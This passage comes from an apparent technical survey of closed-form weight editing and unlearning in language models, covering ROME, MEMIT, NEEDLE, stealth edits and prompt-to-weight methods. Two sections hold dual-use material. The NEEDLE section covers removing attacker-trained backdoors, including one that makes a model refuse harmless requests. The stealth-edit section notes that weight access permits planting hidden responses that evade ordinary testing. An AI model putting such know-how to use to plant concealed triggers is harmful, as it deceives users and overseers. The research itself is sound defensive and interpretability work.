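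This guarantees that the new outputs for the forgotten facts are at right angles to all their old outputs. But P is applied last, so it also removes those directions from the output for every other input. Suppose that W returned (3, 4) for the forgotten fact and (4, 3) for another input. If the rest of D is close to the identity, the second output becomes about (1.12, −0.84), even if the two inputs have nothing in common. A null-space edit spares inputs with suitable keys, whereas the damage here depends on how similar the outputs are. D also acts only on W's outputs, so it can't distinguish two inputs for which W returned the same vector.

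Deleting old outputs from a matrix may damage neighbouring facts, even if only 50 directions out of thousands are removed. Neighbouring CounterFact facts share the old answer, so their outputs probably resemble the deleted ones more than random directions would. The *ZeroUnlearn* paper argues that the deletion leaves nearly all of the matrix's capacity, but this considers only the number of directions. The results on Qwen3-4B are consistent with damage to neighbouring facts. After forgetting 50 facts, MEMIT had cut the old answers' score from 14.4 to 0.8 and left specificity unchanged at 12.8. ZeroUnlearn cut the score to 0.0, but specificity fell to 9.4. On Llama-3.2-3B, ZeroUnlearn's specificity was 20.6 after forgetting 10 facts and 12.2 after 1,000.

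Using an end-of-text marker, "I don't know." or "Hello." as the neutral output gave similar results on all three datasets. Omitting the neutral output weakened forgetting on zsRE, where the old answers scored 30.0 instead of 27.9 on Llama-3.2-3B.

NEEDLE, the method in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), also deletes an output direction, but it protects others. It removes a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model and that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The defender must already know the trigger. NEEDLE finds the backdoor direction b from the difference between average activations with and without the trigger. This direction turned out to overlap with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests, so deleting it would make the model less safe.

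NEEDLE therefore describes refusal by four directions, the columns of a matrix R. It takes the part of b at right angles to all four, u = b − RRᵀb, and computes

W₁ = W − u (bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The new matrix has no output along b, and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. For example, with b = (0.6, 0.8) and a single refusal direction (1, 0), plain deletion turns the output (4, 3) into (1.12, −0.84), which reduces the refusal component from 4 to 1.12. NEEDLE turns it into (4, −3), which keeps the refusal component at 4 and is still orthogonal to b. This requires a larger change, of length 6 instead of 4.8, and the change grows as b gets closer to the refusal directions.

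The edit runs through layers 12 to 34 in order, and each edited layer changes what the next one receives. The refusal components drift as a result, even though each matrix preserves its own. NEEDLE corrects the drift with a ridge solve. For each token of a calibration set, it records the key z that enters the down-projection and the missing amounts d along the four refusal directions, then finds the matrix C that minimises

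Σ ‖Cz − d‖² + λ ‖C‖²

It adds VC to the down-projection, where V is a version of R adjusted so that the correction can't restore the backdoor. This update has the same form as the ridge edit for several keys, with the drift as the residual. The ridge term is essential because a key has more entries than there are calibration tokens.

Across six attacks, NEEDLE cut the share of triggered prompts that produced the attacker's response from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B, and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. Benchmark performance fell by less than 1% on average, and the model's predictions on clean prompts changed much less than after any of four fine-tuning defences. The hardest backdoor to remove was one that makes the model refuse harmless requests, where the behaviour to delete is nearly the same as the behaviour to protect. Up to 15.5% of those attacks still succeeded.

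The closed-form correction itself contributes little to this, and most of the benefit comes from choosing the right directions to protect. In an ablation on one attack against Gemma, deleting b alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 14.0 points. Protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise to 11.6 points, and protecting four without the ridge correction reduced it to 6.7. Adding the correction reduced it to 5.8, while the attack's success rate rose from 2% to 3%.

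### One example's share of the edit

Because GROM's update is an explicit formula, Batorski and colleagues can calculate exactly how much any one forget example contributed to it. Let Kᵢ hold the keys of example i, Dᵢ its wanted shifts, and Δ₋ᵢ the update computed without it. Their result simplifies to

Δ − Δ₋ᵢ = (1/n_f) (Dᵢ − Δ₋ᵢKᵢ) Kᵢᵀ A⁻¹

The bracketed term is the wanted shift minus the combined effect of all the other examples. If the other examples already produce the shift through leakage, this example adds nothing. With one key, the contribution is again a residual times a weighted key, as in ROME, with A⁻¹ in place of the matrix M.

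Calculating Δ₋ᵢ from scratch would take a new inverse for every example. The following identity avoids that:

Dᵢ − Δ₋ᵢKᵢ = (Dᵢ − ΔKᵢ) Mᵢ⁻¹, where Mᵢ = I − (1/n_f) Kᵢᵀ A⁻¹ Kᵢ

Everything on the right is available after the original solve, and Mᵢ has only as many rows as the example has answer tokens.

On TOFU-10%, Batorski and colleagues applied this to all 400 forget examples at layer 15. The most influential example accounted for 4.2% of the update's size, compared with 7.9% when they used 120 examples and 17.3% when they used 40. An example's influence depended mainly on how many distinctive tokens it contained (rank correlation 0.85) and hardly at all on how well the model had memorised the answer.

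They suggest using the calculation to account for individual deletion requests. It gives a person's share of the forgetting edit, not the effect their data had on the model in training. It is exact only for one layer with fixed keys and targets. Leaving out an example would change the edits to earlier layers, and therefore the keys that reach later ones. It would also slightly change the specificity weights.

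When there is only one example to forget, Δ₋ᵢ is zero and that example determines the whole update. The formula still works, but the specificity weight becomes unreliable. In a single 20-token answer, every word that occurs once makes up 5% of the forget tokens. If "was" makes up 1% of the retain tokens, its weight is 0.8, and GROM would suppress it almost as strongly as the person's name. The smallest forget set in the GROM benchmarks had 50 facts.

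## Edits confined to one hidden unit

All the edits so far change a linear map, so they leak to any input that overlaps with the edited key. Editing a single hidden unit can avoid this, because a nonlinearity separates what the unit reads from what it writes. Each unit in a feed-forward block has one row w of the up-projection and one column u of the down-projection. It adds

σ(w·h + b) u

to the block's output, where h is the normalised running vector and b is a bias. If w and b keep the activation at zero for every input except the chosen one, u can supply the correction without changing any other output.

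The change to the down-projection is still a rank-one update, with a row vector that is zero except at the unit's position. Leakage to another input equals that input's activation of the unit divided by the chosen input's activation. Unlike ROME, which uses the keys the model produces, this edit also changes one entry of the key.

### What a threshold adds

Suppose that normalisation gives every h a length of 1, and that the edit should act on τ = (0.6, 0.8). Use τ as the read vector, and let the unit fire only when h·τ, the cosine of the angle between h and τ, exceeds 1 − θ. With a ReLU, scaled so that the activation is 1 at τ itself, the activation is

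max(0, h·τ − (1 − θ)) / θ

| Input h | Cosine with τ | Leakage, linear edit | θ = 0.05 | θ = 0.02 | θ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the chosen input | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.99 | 99% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 96% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 | −100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No linear update could reproduce the column for θ = 0.02. The inputs (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) span the plane, so a matrix change that preserves the outputs for both preserves every output, including the one for τ. The threshold works because the inputs all lie on a sphere, where a flat cut can separate a small cap around any point from the rest. But if (0.71, 0.71) is a rewording of the edited prompt, the edit should leak to it, and lowering θ removes that leakage too.

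*Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to correct mistakes in small language models. It added one unit to the last feed-forward block for each wrong token and trained the unit's read vector, bias and write vector by gradient descent. The training loss included a penalty for firing on a stored sample of other inputs.

One unit has enough capacity for a typical edit. In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025), training a single added unit was enough to fit long-text edits with close to 100% accuracy on three language models. That test measured only whether the unit could produce the new text.

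### A detector built from one prompt

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, replaced most of this training with a formula. They run the prompt once, take the vector that enters the block at the last token, and rescale it to length 1 to get τ. They then overwrite the unit whose read weights have the smallest total size. Its new input to the nonlinearity is

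α (h·τ − (1 − θ)), with θ = 0.005 and α = 10,000

This equals 50 for the chosen prompt and −9,950 for a perpendicular input. The large gain α matters because these models use smooth nonlinearities, GELU and SiLU, which are not exactly zero just below the threshold. As in ROME, only part of the edit is closed-form, because the write vector u still comes from gradient descent. This step optimizes u to make the model produce the new answer, with a penalty on the vector's length.

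Llama models have no bias terms, so the threshold has to come from the input itself. Sutton and colleagues look for a direction v along which every input has nearly the same component. With μ as the average input and C as the covariance around that average, they use

v = C⁺μ / (μ·C⁺μ)

where C⁺ is the pseudoinverse, in case the sample leaves C without an inverse. This is the common formula for row vectors, (Mk)/(k·Mk), with the average input as k. Subtracting the average from the covariance, a mistake in a ROME-style edit, is right here because it favours the shared, nearly constant component, which can act as a bias.

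### The bound on accidental firing

How often will other prompts set off the detector? Sutton and colleagues answer with a measure of how spread out a model's inputs to the block are. Draw two vectors x and y independently from the distribution D of those inputs. The intrinsic dimension at threshold δ is

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P((x − y)·y ≥ δ)

For vectors x and y of length 1, (x − y)·y is their cosine similarity minus 1, so the probability is the share of random pairs that lie close together. Each additional dimension halves this probability. The definition is set so that points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball have n(D, 0) = d.

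The theorem says that a random prompt fires the detector with probability at most

2^(−(1 + n)/2), where n = n(D, 2θ(θ − 2))

A prompt fires the unit only if its vector lies within a certain angle of τ, so the vectors of any two prompts that fire it lie within twice that angle of each other. The chance that two independent random prompts both fire the unit is therefore at most the chance that their vectors lie that close together. Because the prompts are independent, the chance that both fire the unit is the square of the chance that one does, and taking square roots gives the bound.

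With θ = 0.005, the unit fires when the cosine with τ is above 0.995 (an angle of less than 5.7 degrees). The bound on how often it fires depends on the share of random pairs with a cosine above 0.980. If that share is one in a million, at most one prompt in a thousand fires the unit. With θ = 0.05, the bound was about 10% or more in most layers of the models tested, so Sutton and colleagues chose the smaller value.

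The bound holds for any τ and any input distribution, but it assumes that the test prompts are independent of the choice of τ. Like the bound for AlphaEdit, it is an average, so it gives little information about close neighbours. If one prompt in 10,000 concerns the edited subject, a detector could fire on all of them and still have a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The bound also covers one vector per prompt, but a model processes one for every token, so a long text has many chances to fire the unit.

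The intrinsic dimension has to be estimated from a sample, such as 20,000 Wikipedia texts. For Llama and the state-space model Mamba, the theorem also requires the substitute bias to be constant. If the component along v were 1% low for some prompt, the cosine threshold for firing would drop from 0.995 to about 0.985, considerably widening the trigger region.

### Experiments on the bound

Sutton and colleagues tested edits on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. They took 1,000 prompts each from CounterFact and zsRE where the model's answer differed from the dataset's, and edited the answers one at a time. In middle and late layers, almost no other prompt from the same dataset triggered the detector. Early layers had a low intrinsic dimension and gave weaker results, consistent with the theorem. The dimension was highest about halfway through the models, and edits worked best there.

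They also ran 1,000 CounterFact detectors on up to 10,000 texts from the Pile, a varied collection of documents. None fired in Llama or GPT-J, and the average false-positive rate in Mamba was 0.016%.

To measure side effects, Sutton and colleagues compared the perplexity of the edited and original models on the original model's replies to other prompts. Single-unit edits raised perplexity by 0.07% on Llama and 0.08% on GPT-J, compared with 3.6% and 6.8% for ROME. The GPT-J comparison used layer 18 rather than ROME's default of layer 6, which may have put ROME at a disadvantage. ROME is also meant to make edits carry over to rephrased prompts, which Sutton and colleagues did not measure.

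For many edits at once, a separate block contains one unit per edit. This block subtracts the average input before rescaling to length 1, which spreads the inputs out. In layer 18 of GPT-J, the intrinsic dimension was 16.7 with this step, compared with 13.9 in the space used by GRACE, an earlier editor that looks up corrections in a table of stored inputs. For one detector, the corresponding bounds are about 0.2% and 0.6%.

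With 10,000 CounterFact edits in the block, at least 99.8% still worked, and no more than 0.08% of the remaining CounterFact prompts triggered a detector. The theorem alone can't explain that result, because adding up a 0.2% bound over 10,000 detectors gives no useful limit.

Sutton and colleagues warn that the same precision would let someone with access to a model's weights plant a hidden response that ordinary testing is unlikely to find.

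### Installing an association into a spare unit

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin also computes the write vector directly, so the edit needs no gradient search. The test model, which has 12 layers and roughly 124 million parameters, is the same one used in Oskin's covariance ablation. Each edit installs a rule of the form "after token A, predict token B" for a random pair of common tokens.

The read vector is the average input to the layer when A is the current token, minus the average over many candidate tokens. The write vector is the direction that most directly raises B's score. The edit puts both vectors into the hidden unit that is least active on ordinary text. At the weakest strength that worked, B moved from rank 578 to rank 1 where A occurred, and only from 778 to 782 elsewhere. Loss on held-out text rose from 3.173 to 3.181 nats, or about 0.25%. Part of that rise comes from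 the intended effect, since B is usually the wrong next token after A in real text.

Oskin tested these edits further on 23 token pairs at five depths and five strengths, and counted an edit as successful if B reached the top ten after A, B was not promoted elsewhere, and loss rose by less than 10%. Only 25% succeeded, but adding a threshold to the read vector raised this to 75%. The loss criterion is lenient, because a 10% rise from this model's starting loss would increase perplexity by more than a third.

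This model has no biases either, so Oskin builds the threshold from x̄/(x̄·x̄), where x̄ is the average input. Written as a row, this vector is the pseudoinverse of x̄, and its dot product with most inputs is close to 1. Subtracting t times this vector from the read vector therefore lowers the unit's input by about t in most cases. Oskin sets t using text in which A is absent.

To compare these edits with rank-one edits, Oskin made both kinds at layer 10, varied the strength of each separately, and recorded the smallest rise in loss at which B reached the top ten. The rank-one figures in the table come from the covariance ablation.

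| Edit | B's rank after A | Rise in held-out loss, nats | B's rank elsewhere, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spare unit with a threshold | Top ten | 0.0016 | 1.02 |
| Rank-one update, closed-form value | Top ten | 0.0681 | 0.81 |
| ROME as published, gradient-searched value | First | 0.611 | 0.80 |

The single-unit edit reached the top ten with about a fortieth of the damage done by the closed-form rank-one update. However, Oskin had more settings to choose from for the single-unit edit, having also varied the threshold and a correction for leakage. Without the threshold, it did 0.0032 nats of damage, still about a twentieth of the damage from the rank-one update.

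The published ROME figure is for reaching first place, so comparing it with 0.0016 would be misleading. A closer comparison is the 0.008-nat rise when the single-unit edit reached first place in the earlier sweep, although that sweep covered every layer. The advantage is large either way, but the evidence comes from token pairs in one small model. Facts about subjects with multi-token names are a harder test.

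### Which units make good sites

A threshold helps only if the unit's output is near zero below it. Oskin trained a version of the model with sigmoid units, which output 0.5 when their input is zero. In that version, 1% of installs passed, and adding a threshold raised this to 4%. A sigmoid unit can only push B up elsewhere, whereas a GELU unit pushes it down a little because GELU is slightly negative just below zero. Adding a ridge solve that made other units in the layer cancel the constant leak raised the success rate to 33%.

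The firing pattern also matters when the edit changes what an existing unit writes. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained a model whose units tend to be either fully on or fully off. Among 294 edited units, editing those that were nearly always close to fully on or fully off changed predictions at other positions about 370 times less than editing the least decisive ones, for the same effect on the target. Depth may explain part of this gap, because the least decisive units were mostly in the first layers. The edits were better confined than edits to an ordinary model, but they changed predictions nearly as much in total (0.019 against 0.026), counting every position, including those where the edited unit fires.

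Oskin's later experiments in *Through the Looking Glass* show that an ordinary GELU unit can respond to a combination of two conditions, contrary to what the earlier paper argues. Adding two read vectors and setting the threshold above what either supplies alone makes the unit fire only when both conditions hold. With an attention head installed to signal that token C had appeared in the previous 48 tokens, 28 of 90 attempts made B likely after A only when C had appeared. No attempt succeeded without the head.

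### The unit and the narrow trigger

Each edit to an existing block uses up a hidden unit, but the loss is small if the editor chooses the unit well. In GPT-J, three single-unit edits left perplexity on the Pile unchanged to four decimal places, while accuracy on a short reasoning test fell from 48.90% to 48.44%. Setting the same unit to zero without installing anything also gave 48.44%, so losing the unit caused the drop.

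Adding new units avoids this loss but changes the shape of the network. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes another option for watermarking image models, adding the detector's weights to those of a working unit. This preserves most of the unit's original behavior, but the unit then also responds to other inputs.

The narrow trigger is a more serious problem for anyone correcting a fact. Sutton and colleagues' detector recognises one prompt. A detector built for a prompt with one set of typing errors rarely fired on the same prompt with different errors, so it will probably miss most rephrasings too. Oskin's install has a much wider trigger, because its read vector is an average over many contexts and responds to token A in any sentence. It would still miss a synonym of A, and it would fire in sentences where A is unrelated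 to the intended fact.

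## Whether one edit reaches paraphrases, consequences and look-alike prompts

An edit to a linear layer has no threshold to limit which inputs it affects, unlike Sutton and colleagues' detector. Every other input x receives a fraction of the shift made at the edited key k. This fraction, the leakage, is (k·Mx)/(k·Mk), where M is the method's weighting of key space. The same overlap between keys can therefore extend an edit to a rephrased prompt or wrongly apply it to another subject.

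Suppose a key is the sum of two perpendicular parts, a subject part with squared length S and a wording part with squared length T. A rephrasing keeps the subject part and replaces the wording part with a perpendicular one. A look-alike prompt, which is the same sentence about someone else, keeps the wording part and replaces the subject part in the same way. If M is the identity, the rephrasing receives S/(S + T) of the shift and the look-alike receives T/(S + T), so the two shares add up to 100%. For example, they are 80% and 20% if S is 4 and T is 1, and 50% each if S and T are equal.

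A good choice of M can improve both shares at once. If S and T are equal, giving the wording directions a quarter of the subject directions' weight brings the shares back to 80% and 20%. Covariance weighting improves both shares only if ordinary text uses the wording directions more heavily than the subject directions.

In a GPT-style model, a token's key depends only on that token and the ones before it. "Chrome was developed by" and "Chrome is a product of" therefore produce the same key at "Chrome", and the edit applies the full shift to both. The second prompt may still not produce "Apple", because the gradient search tuned the value to the first wording. A rephrasing changes the subject's key only if it changes the words before the subject, as "Who developed Chrome?" does. Even then, part of the shift may be enough, since the new answer only has to become more likely than the alternatives.

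### Rephrasings at different depths

In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much rephrasing a prompt changes the subject's key in GPT-J. They took 500 facts from MQuAKE, a benchmark that tests whether an edited model can reason with its new facts, and compared the subject's key in each fact's editing prompt with its key in a rephrased prompt. The average cosine similarity fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

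They also made ROME edits at four depths and asked two kinds of question. One kind rephrased the edited fact, and the other required combining it with a second fact, as in "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The model must first identify the Burj Khalifa and then place it in the United Arab Emirates. An edit to the first step might make the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, which changes the right answer to France. An edit to the second step might move the Burj Khalifa to Spain. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

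| Edited layer | Rephrasing, first-step edit | Rephrasing, second-step edit | Two-step question, first-step edit | Two-step question, second-step edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 79.7 | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 72.1 | 22.5 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 52.6 | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 28.1 | 3.3 | 10.0 |

Success on rephrasings fell with key similarity, and He and colleagues think the diverging keys partly caused this. Plain cosine similarity is only a rough guide to how much of an edit reaches a rephrasing, because ROME's leakage depends on the keys' overlap under the inverse covariance. A similarity of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that half the shift reaches the rephrasing.

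Late edits also leave fewer layers in which attention can carry the change from the subject to the end of the question. That can't be the whole explanation, because on 100 CounterFact facts, edits at layer 20 still worked on 94% of their own prompts but only 73% of rephrasings. Either the rephrased prompts' keys were too far from the edited key, or the value worked only for the original wording. The CounterFact figure is much higher than the 28% to 32% on MQuAKE, at least partly because CounterFact's scoring is more lenient.

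### Questions that need a second fact

Edits to the first step worked best in early layers, and edits to the second step worked best in late ones. The timing of the keys may explain this. The question about the tallest building never mentions the Burj Khalifa, so no token supplies its key directly. The model has to work out which building is meant, and the result appears in its running vectors only after several layers. An edit at layer 5 that moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain comes too early to act on it. A late edit to the first step has the opposite problem, because the model has already begun looking up the country. Someone who edits a fact can't know which step it will serve in future questions, so no single layer suits every case.

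Even with the edit at the best layer, the model answered most two-step questions wrong. Sometimes it stopped halfway and answered "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". He and colleagues estimated how often this happened by removing the intermediate answer from the model's options and counting how many more questions it then got right. By this measure, the intermediate answer displaced 30% of otherwise right answers after an edit at layer 5, compared with 3% in the unedited model. The size of this effect is uncertain because the counts of right answers behind these percentages don't match the accuracies in the main results for any total number of questions.

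Their remedy is to write the same fact into several layers. Editing six layers instead of layer 5 alone raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from second-step edits, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%, while accuracy for first-step edits fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. Specificity on CounterFact also fell, from 76.3% to 17.0%.

This pattern suggests that the model may not have been reasoning better. After a second-step edit, the right answer to the two-step question is the inserted answer, "Spain". A model that answers "Spain" to most questions about locations will get it right without identifying any building. This shortcut doesn't work for first-step edits, where the inserted answer is the Eiffel Tower but the right answer is France, and the method did worse on those edits. The loss of specificity is unsurprising, because He and colleagues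 computed each of the six edits on the unedited model, so each was strong enough to work alone, and then applied all six together. MEMIT also edits several layers, but divides the change among them.

### Consequences in models trained on controlled data

When an edit to GPT-J fails to change a consequence of the edited fact, it is hard to tell whether the model derived that consequence from the fact or had memorised it separately. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) avoided some of this uncertainty by training small models (six layers, 31 million parameters) from scratch on artificial facts. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relation, and every token in the invented vocabulary has only one role.

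The simplest dataset has 120,000 subjects with six unrelated facts each, and a single ROME edit failed on it about 5% of the time. In a second dataset, two relations always have matching answers, so the first determines the second. ROME changed the first fact in every case, but the second changed to match only 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model was left with combinations of answers that never occur in its training data.

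The third dataset contains chains such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield", with all three statements in the training text. After an edit to Mary's employer, the model's answer about where she lives almost never changed. Fine-tuning did no better, so the failure isn't specific to closed-form editing.

A lack of key overlap can't explain it either. In these artificial sentences the subject comes before the relation, so every question about Mary produces the same key at her name. The full shift reaches the question about her home, but the value contains nothing that would change the answer, because the search for that value only had to make the new employer likely.

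The model had probably memorised the homes one by one. Adding the chains reduced the number of subjects it could learn from 120,000 to about 80,000, although the links between employers and towns would add only about 41,000 bits to the basic dataset's 21 million or so. One model trained five times longer on 120,000 subjects still reached only 85% accuracy on direct facts and 88% on implied ones. If a model stores a consequence as a separate fact, an editor has to change it separately. Larger models trained on varied text may derive more consequences than this one did, as the successes on MQuAKE suggest.

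It isn't always clear what the consequences of a false fact should be. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, ask what else should change if a model learns that Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, was basketball's most valuable player in 1998, for example whether Miller should now have played for Jordan's team. To get definite answers, they arranged 2,048 artificial entities in three different circular orders. The facts state which entity lies one to four places away in either direction, so changing one neighbour should change several other facts.

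A small transformer trained on these facts arranged its internal vectors for the entities in rings. When Nishi and colleagues edited one fact with ROME, the rings became distorted, and the model got worse at recalling other facts and at inferring new ones. The damage was greater when the old and new answers were further apart around the ring. This is probably because a more distant answer requires a larger residual, so under the leakage formula the same percentage of leakage moves every other entity further. Some of the damage may also be unavoidable, because no ring can represent the new neighbour and all the old facts at once. Nishi and colleagues found similar distortions in Llama and Mamba models when they edited facts about the days of the week.

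### Prompts that share the edit's wording

Look-alike prompts test whether the overlap makes an edit affect prompts it shouldn't. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, made 2,000 AlphaEdit edits in sequence to Llama-3-8B and then tested prompts about subjects they hadn't edited. Some prompts reused an edit's sentence with another name, so "Justin Fleming was originally from" could become "Andrew Durante was originally from". The others asked for the same facts about the same unedited subjects, but a language model had reworded them to avoid the edit's vocabulary.

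| Change after the edits | Same wording as the edit | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Share of probability that moved, among the top candidates | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| An inserted answer appeared in the top 50 | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| An inserted answer appeared in the top 100 | 14.2% | 7.2% |

Inserted answers appeared about twice as often when the prompt shared the edit's wording. However, shared wording made a fairly small difference to how often the top prediction changed. It also changed for about half of the reworded prompts, so most of the disturbance came from something other than shared words. The two sets of prompts may also have differed before editing. If the model was less sure of its answers to one set, smaller shifts would have changed them. The test followed 2,000 edits, so it doesn't establish how strong the effect is after one.

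The shared words in the Durante example come after the name, so they can't make the two subjects' keys more alike. The cause may instead be the value, because the gradient search chooses a shift that produces the new answer when followed by "was originally from". If the edit also adds some of that shift at another name, following that name with the same words makes the same answer more likely. The edit may also affect the later words directly, since every token passes through the edited matrix.

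Rizwan and colleagues also checked whether a sentence's internal vector in unedited Llama and Gemma models was closer to that of a paraphrase or to that of a similarly worded sentence with a different meaning. The similarly worded sentence was often closer, especially near the middle of the network. This happened less in later layers but did not disappear. In the simple model above, the wording part outweighs the subject part in these cases. However, the comparison used the sentence's last token or an average over the sentence, while ROME and AlphaEdit take their keys at the subject's last token, where they may depend less on wording.

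### When the old answer returns

An edited model can also give the new answer to a prompt on its own but the old answer when other text comes before it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They tested three kinds of preceding text. For an edit that changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to the BBC, these would be a short Wikipedia summary of Apple, the word "Apple" repeated many times, or a question asking whether Cook works for Apple. The table shows how often LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer when such text was added.

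| Editor | After a Wikipedia summary | After repetition | After a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| r-ROME | 55.0% | 64.4% | 40.5% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Without the added text, all these editors had an efficacy above 96%. The failure rates with added text don't estimate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already returned to its old answer. The ranking of the editors also changed between models. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct returned to the old answer after 53.6% of the Wikipedia summaries when edited with AlphaEdit and 34.5% when edited with MEMIT.

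The added text seems to weaken the new answer by changing the running vector at the subject. When Xie and colleagues copied that vector in early layers from a run with the added text into a run without it, the new answer became less likely. The leakage formula predicts this if the added text moves the subject's key away from the one the editor used.

Then attention in later layers brings the old answer to the end of the prompt. In the model edited with ROME, switching off the attention heads that contributed most to the old answer cut the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. The new answer's probability rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so those heads account for part of the effect.

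Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. The model may instead be copying, because all three kinds of added text contain the old answer. After "Apple" ten times in a row, a model might well output "Apple" for someone whose employer it had never learned. Repeating a third company's name would help separate the two explanations. If the model output that name just as readily, the return of the old answer would be little evidence of what the edit left behind.

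The old answer also survived in He and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J, where it remained among the ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases after a ROME edit. A rank-one update adds a shift in one layer and leaves the other layers' contributions in place, so anything that weakens the shift can make the old answer the most likely one again.

### What a prompt does to one layer

Putting a new fact in the prompt is the usual alternative to editing it into the weights. By the theorem of Dherin and colleagues from the first section, the two can be exactly equivalent for a single token. Let a be the attention output that enters a feed-forward block without the prompt text, and a′ the output with it. If W is the block's first matrix, the prompt changes the result of the multiplication from Wa to Wa′. The smallest weight change with the same effect is

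Δ = W(a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is the single-sample edit with a as the key and W(a′ − a) as the residual. If the block has a skip connection around the feed-forward part, the equivalence also requires adding a vector to the output. Dherin and colleagues tested the full version in a ten-layer transformer and found that the outputs with the prompt and with the changed weights differed by about one part in a million.

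The result is exact for one token, but the next token needs a different Δ. Suppose that W is the identity and that the prompt adds (0, 1) to the attention output of every token. For a = (1, 0), the formula gives a Δ that correctly produces (1, 1). With the same Δ, (2, 0) becomes (2, 2) instead of (2, 1), and (0, 1) stays the same instead of becoming (0, 2). So even a prompt that affects every token identically doesn't correspond to one fixed matrix change. Adding a fixed vector would reproduce the prompt's effect exactly in this example, but real prompts affect different tokens differently.

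The theorem holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge. It therefore doesn't show that models learn from prompts by a process like ROME.

They then looked for a single fixed weight change that could replace a prompt on many inputs. They fitted the change by least squares to between 1 and 100 sample queries, using a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression problems, and tested it on 100 other queries. A change fitted to very few queries matched those queries but not the new ones, and this gap closed as the number of samples grew. With one sample, the smallest least-squares solution is the single-sample pseudoinverse edit, so the experiment shows how poorly such an edit can replace a prompt.

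### Turning a prompt into a reusable edit

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, extended this approach to a language model, Gemma 3 1B. They run a set of example questions and answers through the original model with the prompt text and record the attention outputs at every layer. Then they run the same examples without the prompt. At each layer, the difference between the two runs gives a residual for every token, and the weight change is

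Δ = (Σ W(aᵢ′ − aᵢ) aᵢᵀ) (Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

This is the closed-form solution for many examples, and they can add a ridge term to it. They also average the differences aᵢ′ − aᵢ to get a vector to add to the block's output. After changing one layer, they rerun the examples without the prompt before changing the next, so that edits to later layers can correct the error left by earlier ones. Gemma needs separate solves for its gate and up matrices. It also has no bias to hold the added vector, so a third solve builds that vector into the down-projection.

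The method reproduced some instructions better than others. With ten examples and no instruction in the prompt, the edited model added or multiplied three single-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, though this was the best result over ten editing steps, each tested on only 20 problems. Accuracy in naming a country's capital fell from 79.0% with the instruction in the prompt to 47.6% with the edit, and accuracy in picking the first item of a list fell from 83.3% to 31.7%.

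To test new facts, Mazzawi and colleagues gave the model a dictionary that paired random numbers, then turned the dictionary into a weight change. They built the change from questions in three phrasings and tested it on those three and on three others.

| Entries in the dictionary | Accuracy, same phrasings | Accuracy, other phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
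| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

The perfect score for one entry is weak evidence about a single-sample edit, because a model that answered every prompt with the same number would also score 100%. With four or more entries, accuracy was lower on the other phrasings, and the gap widened as the dictionary grew.

A likely reason is that the keys are nearly parallel, because questions about different entries differ only in one number. A new phrasing can easily disturb the small differences that tell 32 entries apart, and three phrasings per entry were evidently too few to prevent this. More phrasings or a larger ridge term might improve transfer. Mazzawi and colleagues didn't measure what their edits do to unrelated prompts, so it is unknown how much the edits that achieved some transfer harmed those prompts.

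## Many single edits applied in sequence

People who correct a deployed model usually notice its errors one at a time, so each new edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed. The new edit can partly undo the earlier ones even if every edit is correct on its own. The sudden collapses in ROME were different because mismatched keys caused them.

Suppose that the key for "Chrome" is (3, 4) and an edit shifts its output by (5, 0). A later edit should move the output for "Firefox" by (0, 5) from its original value. With plain pseudoinverse edits, the Firefox edit changes Chrome's output by

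r (k_F·k_C) / (k_F·k_F)

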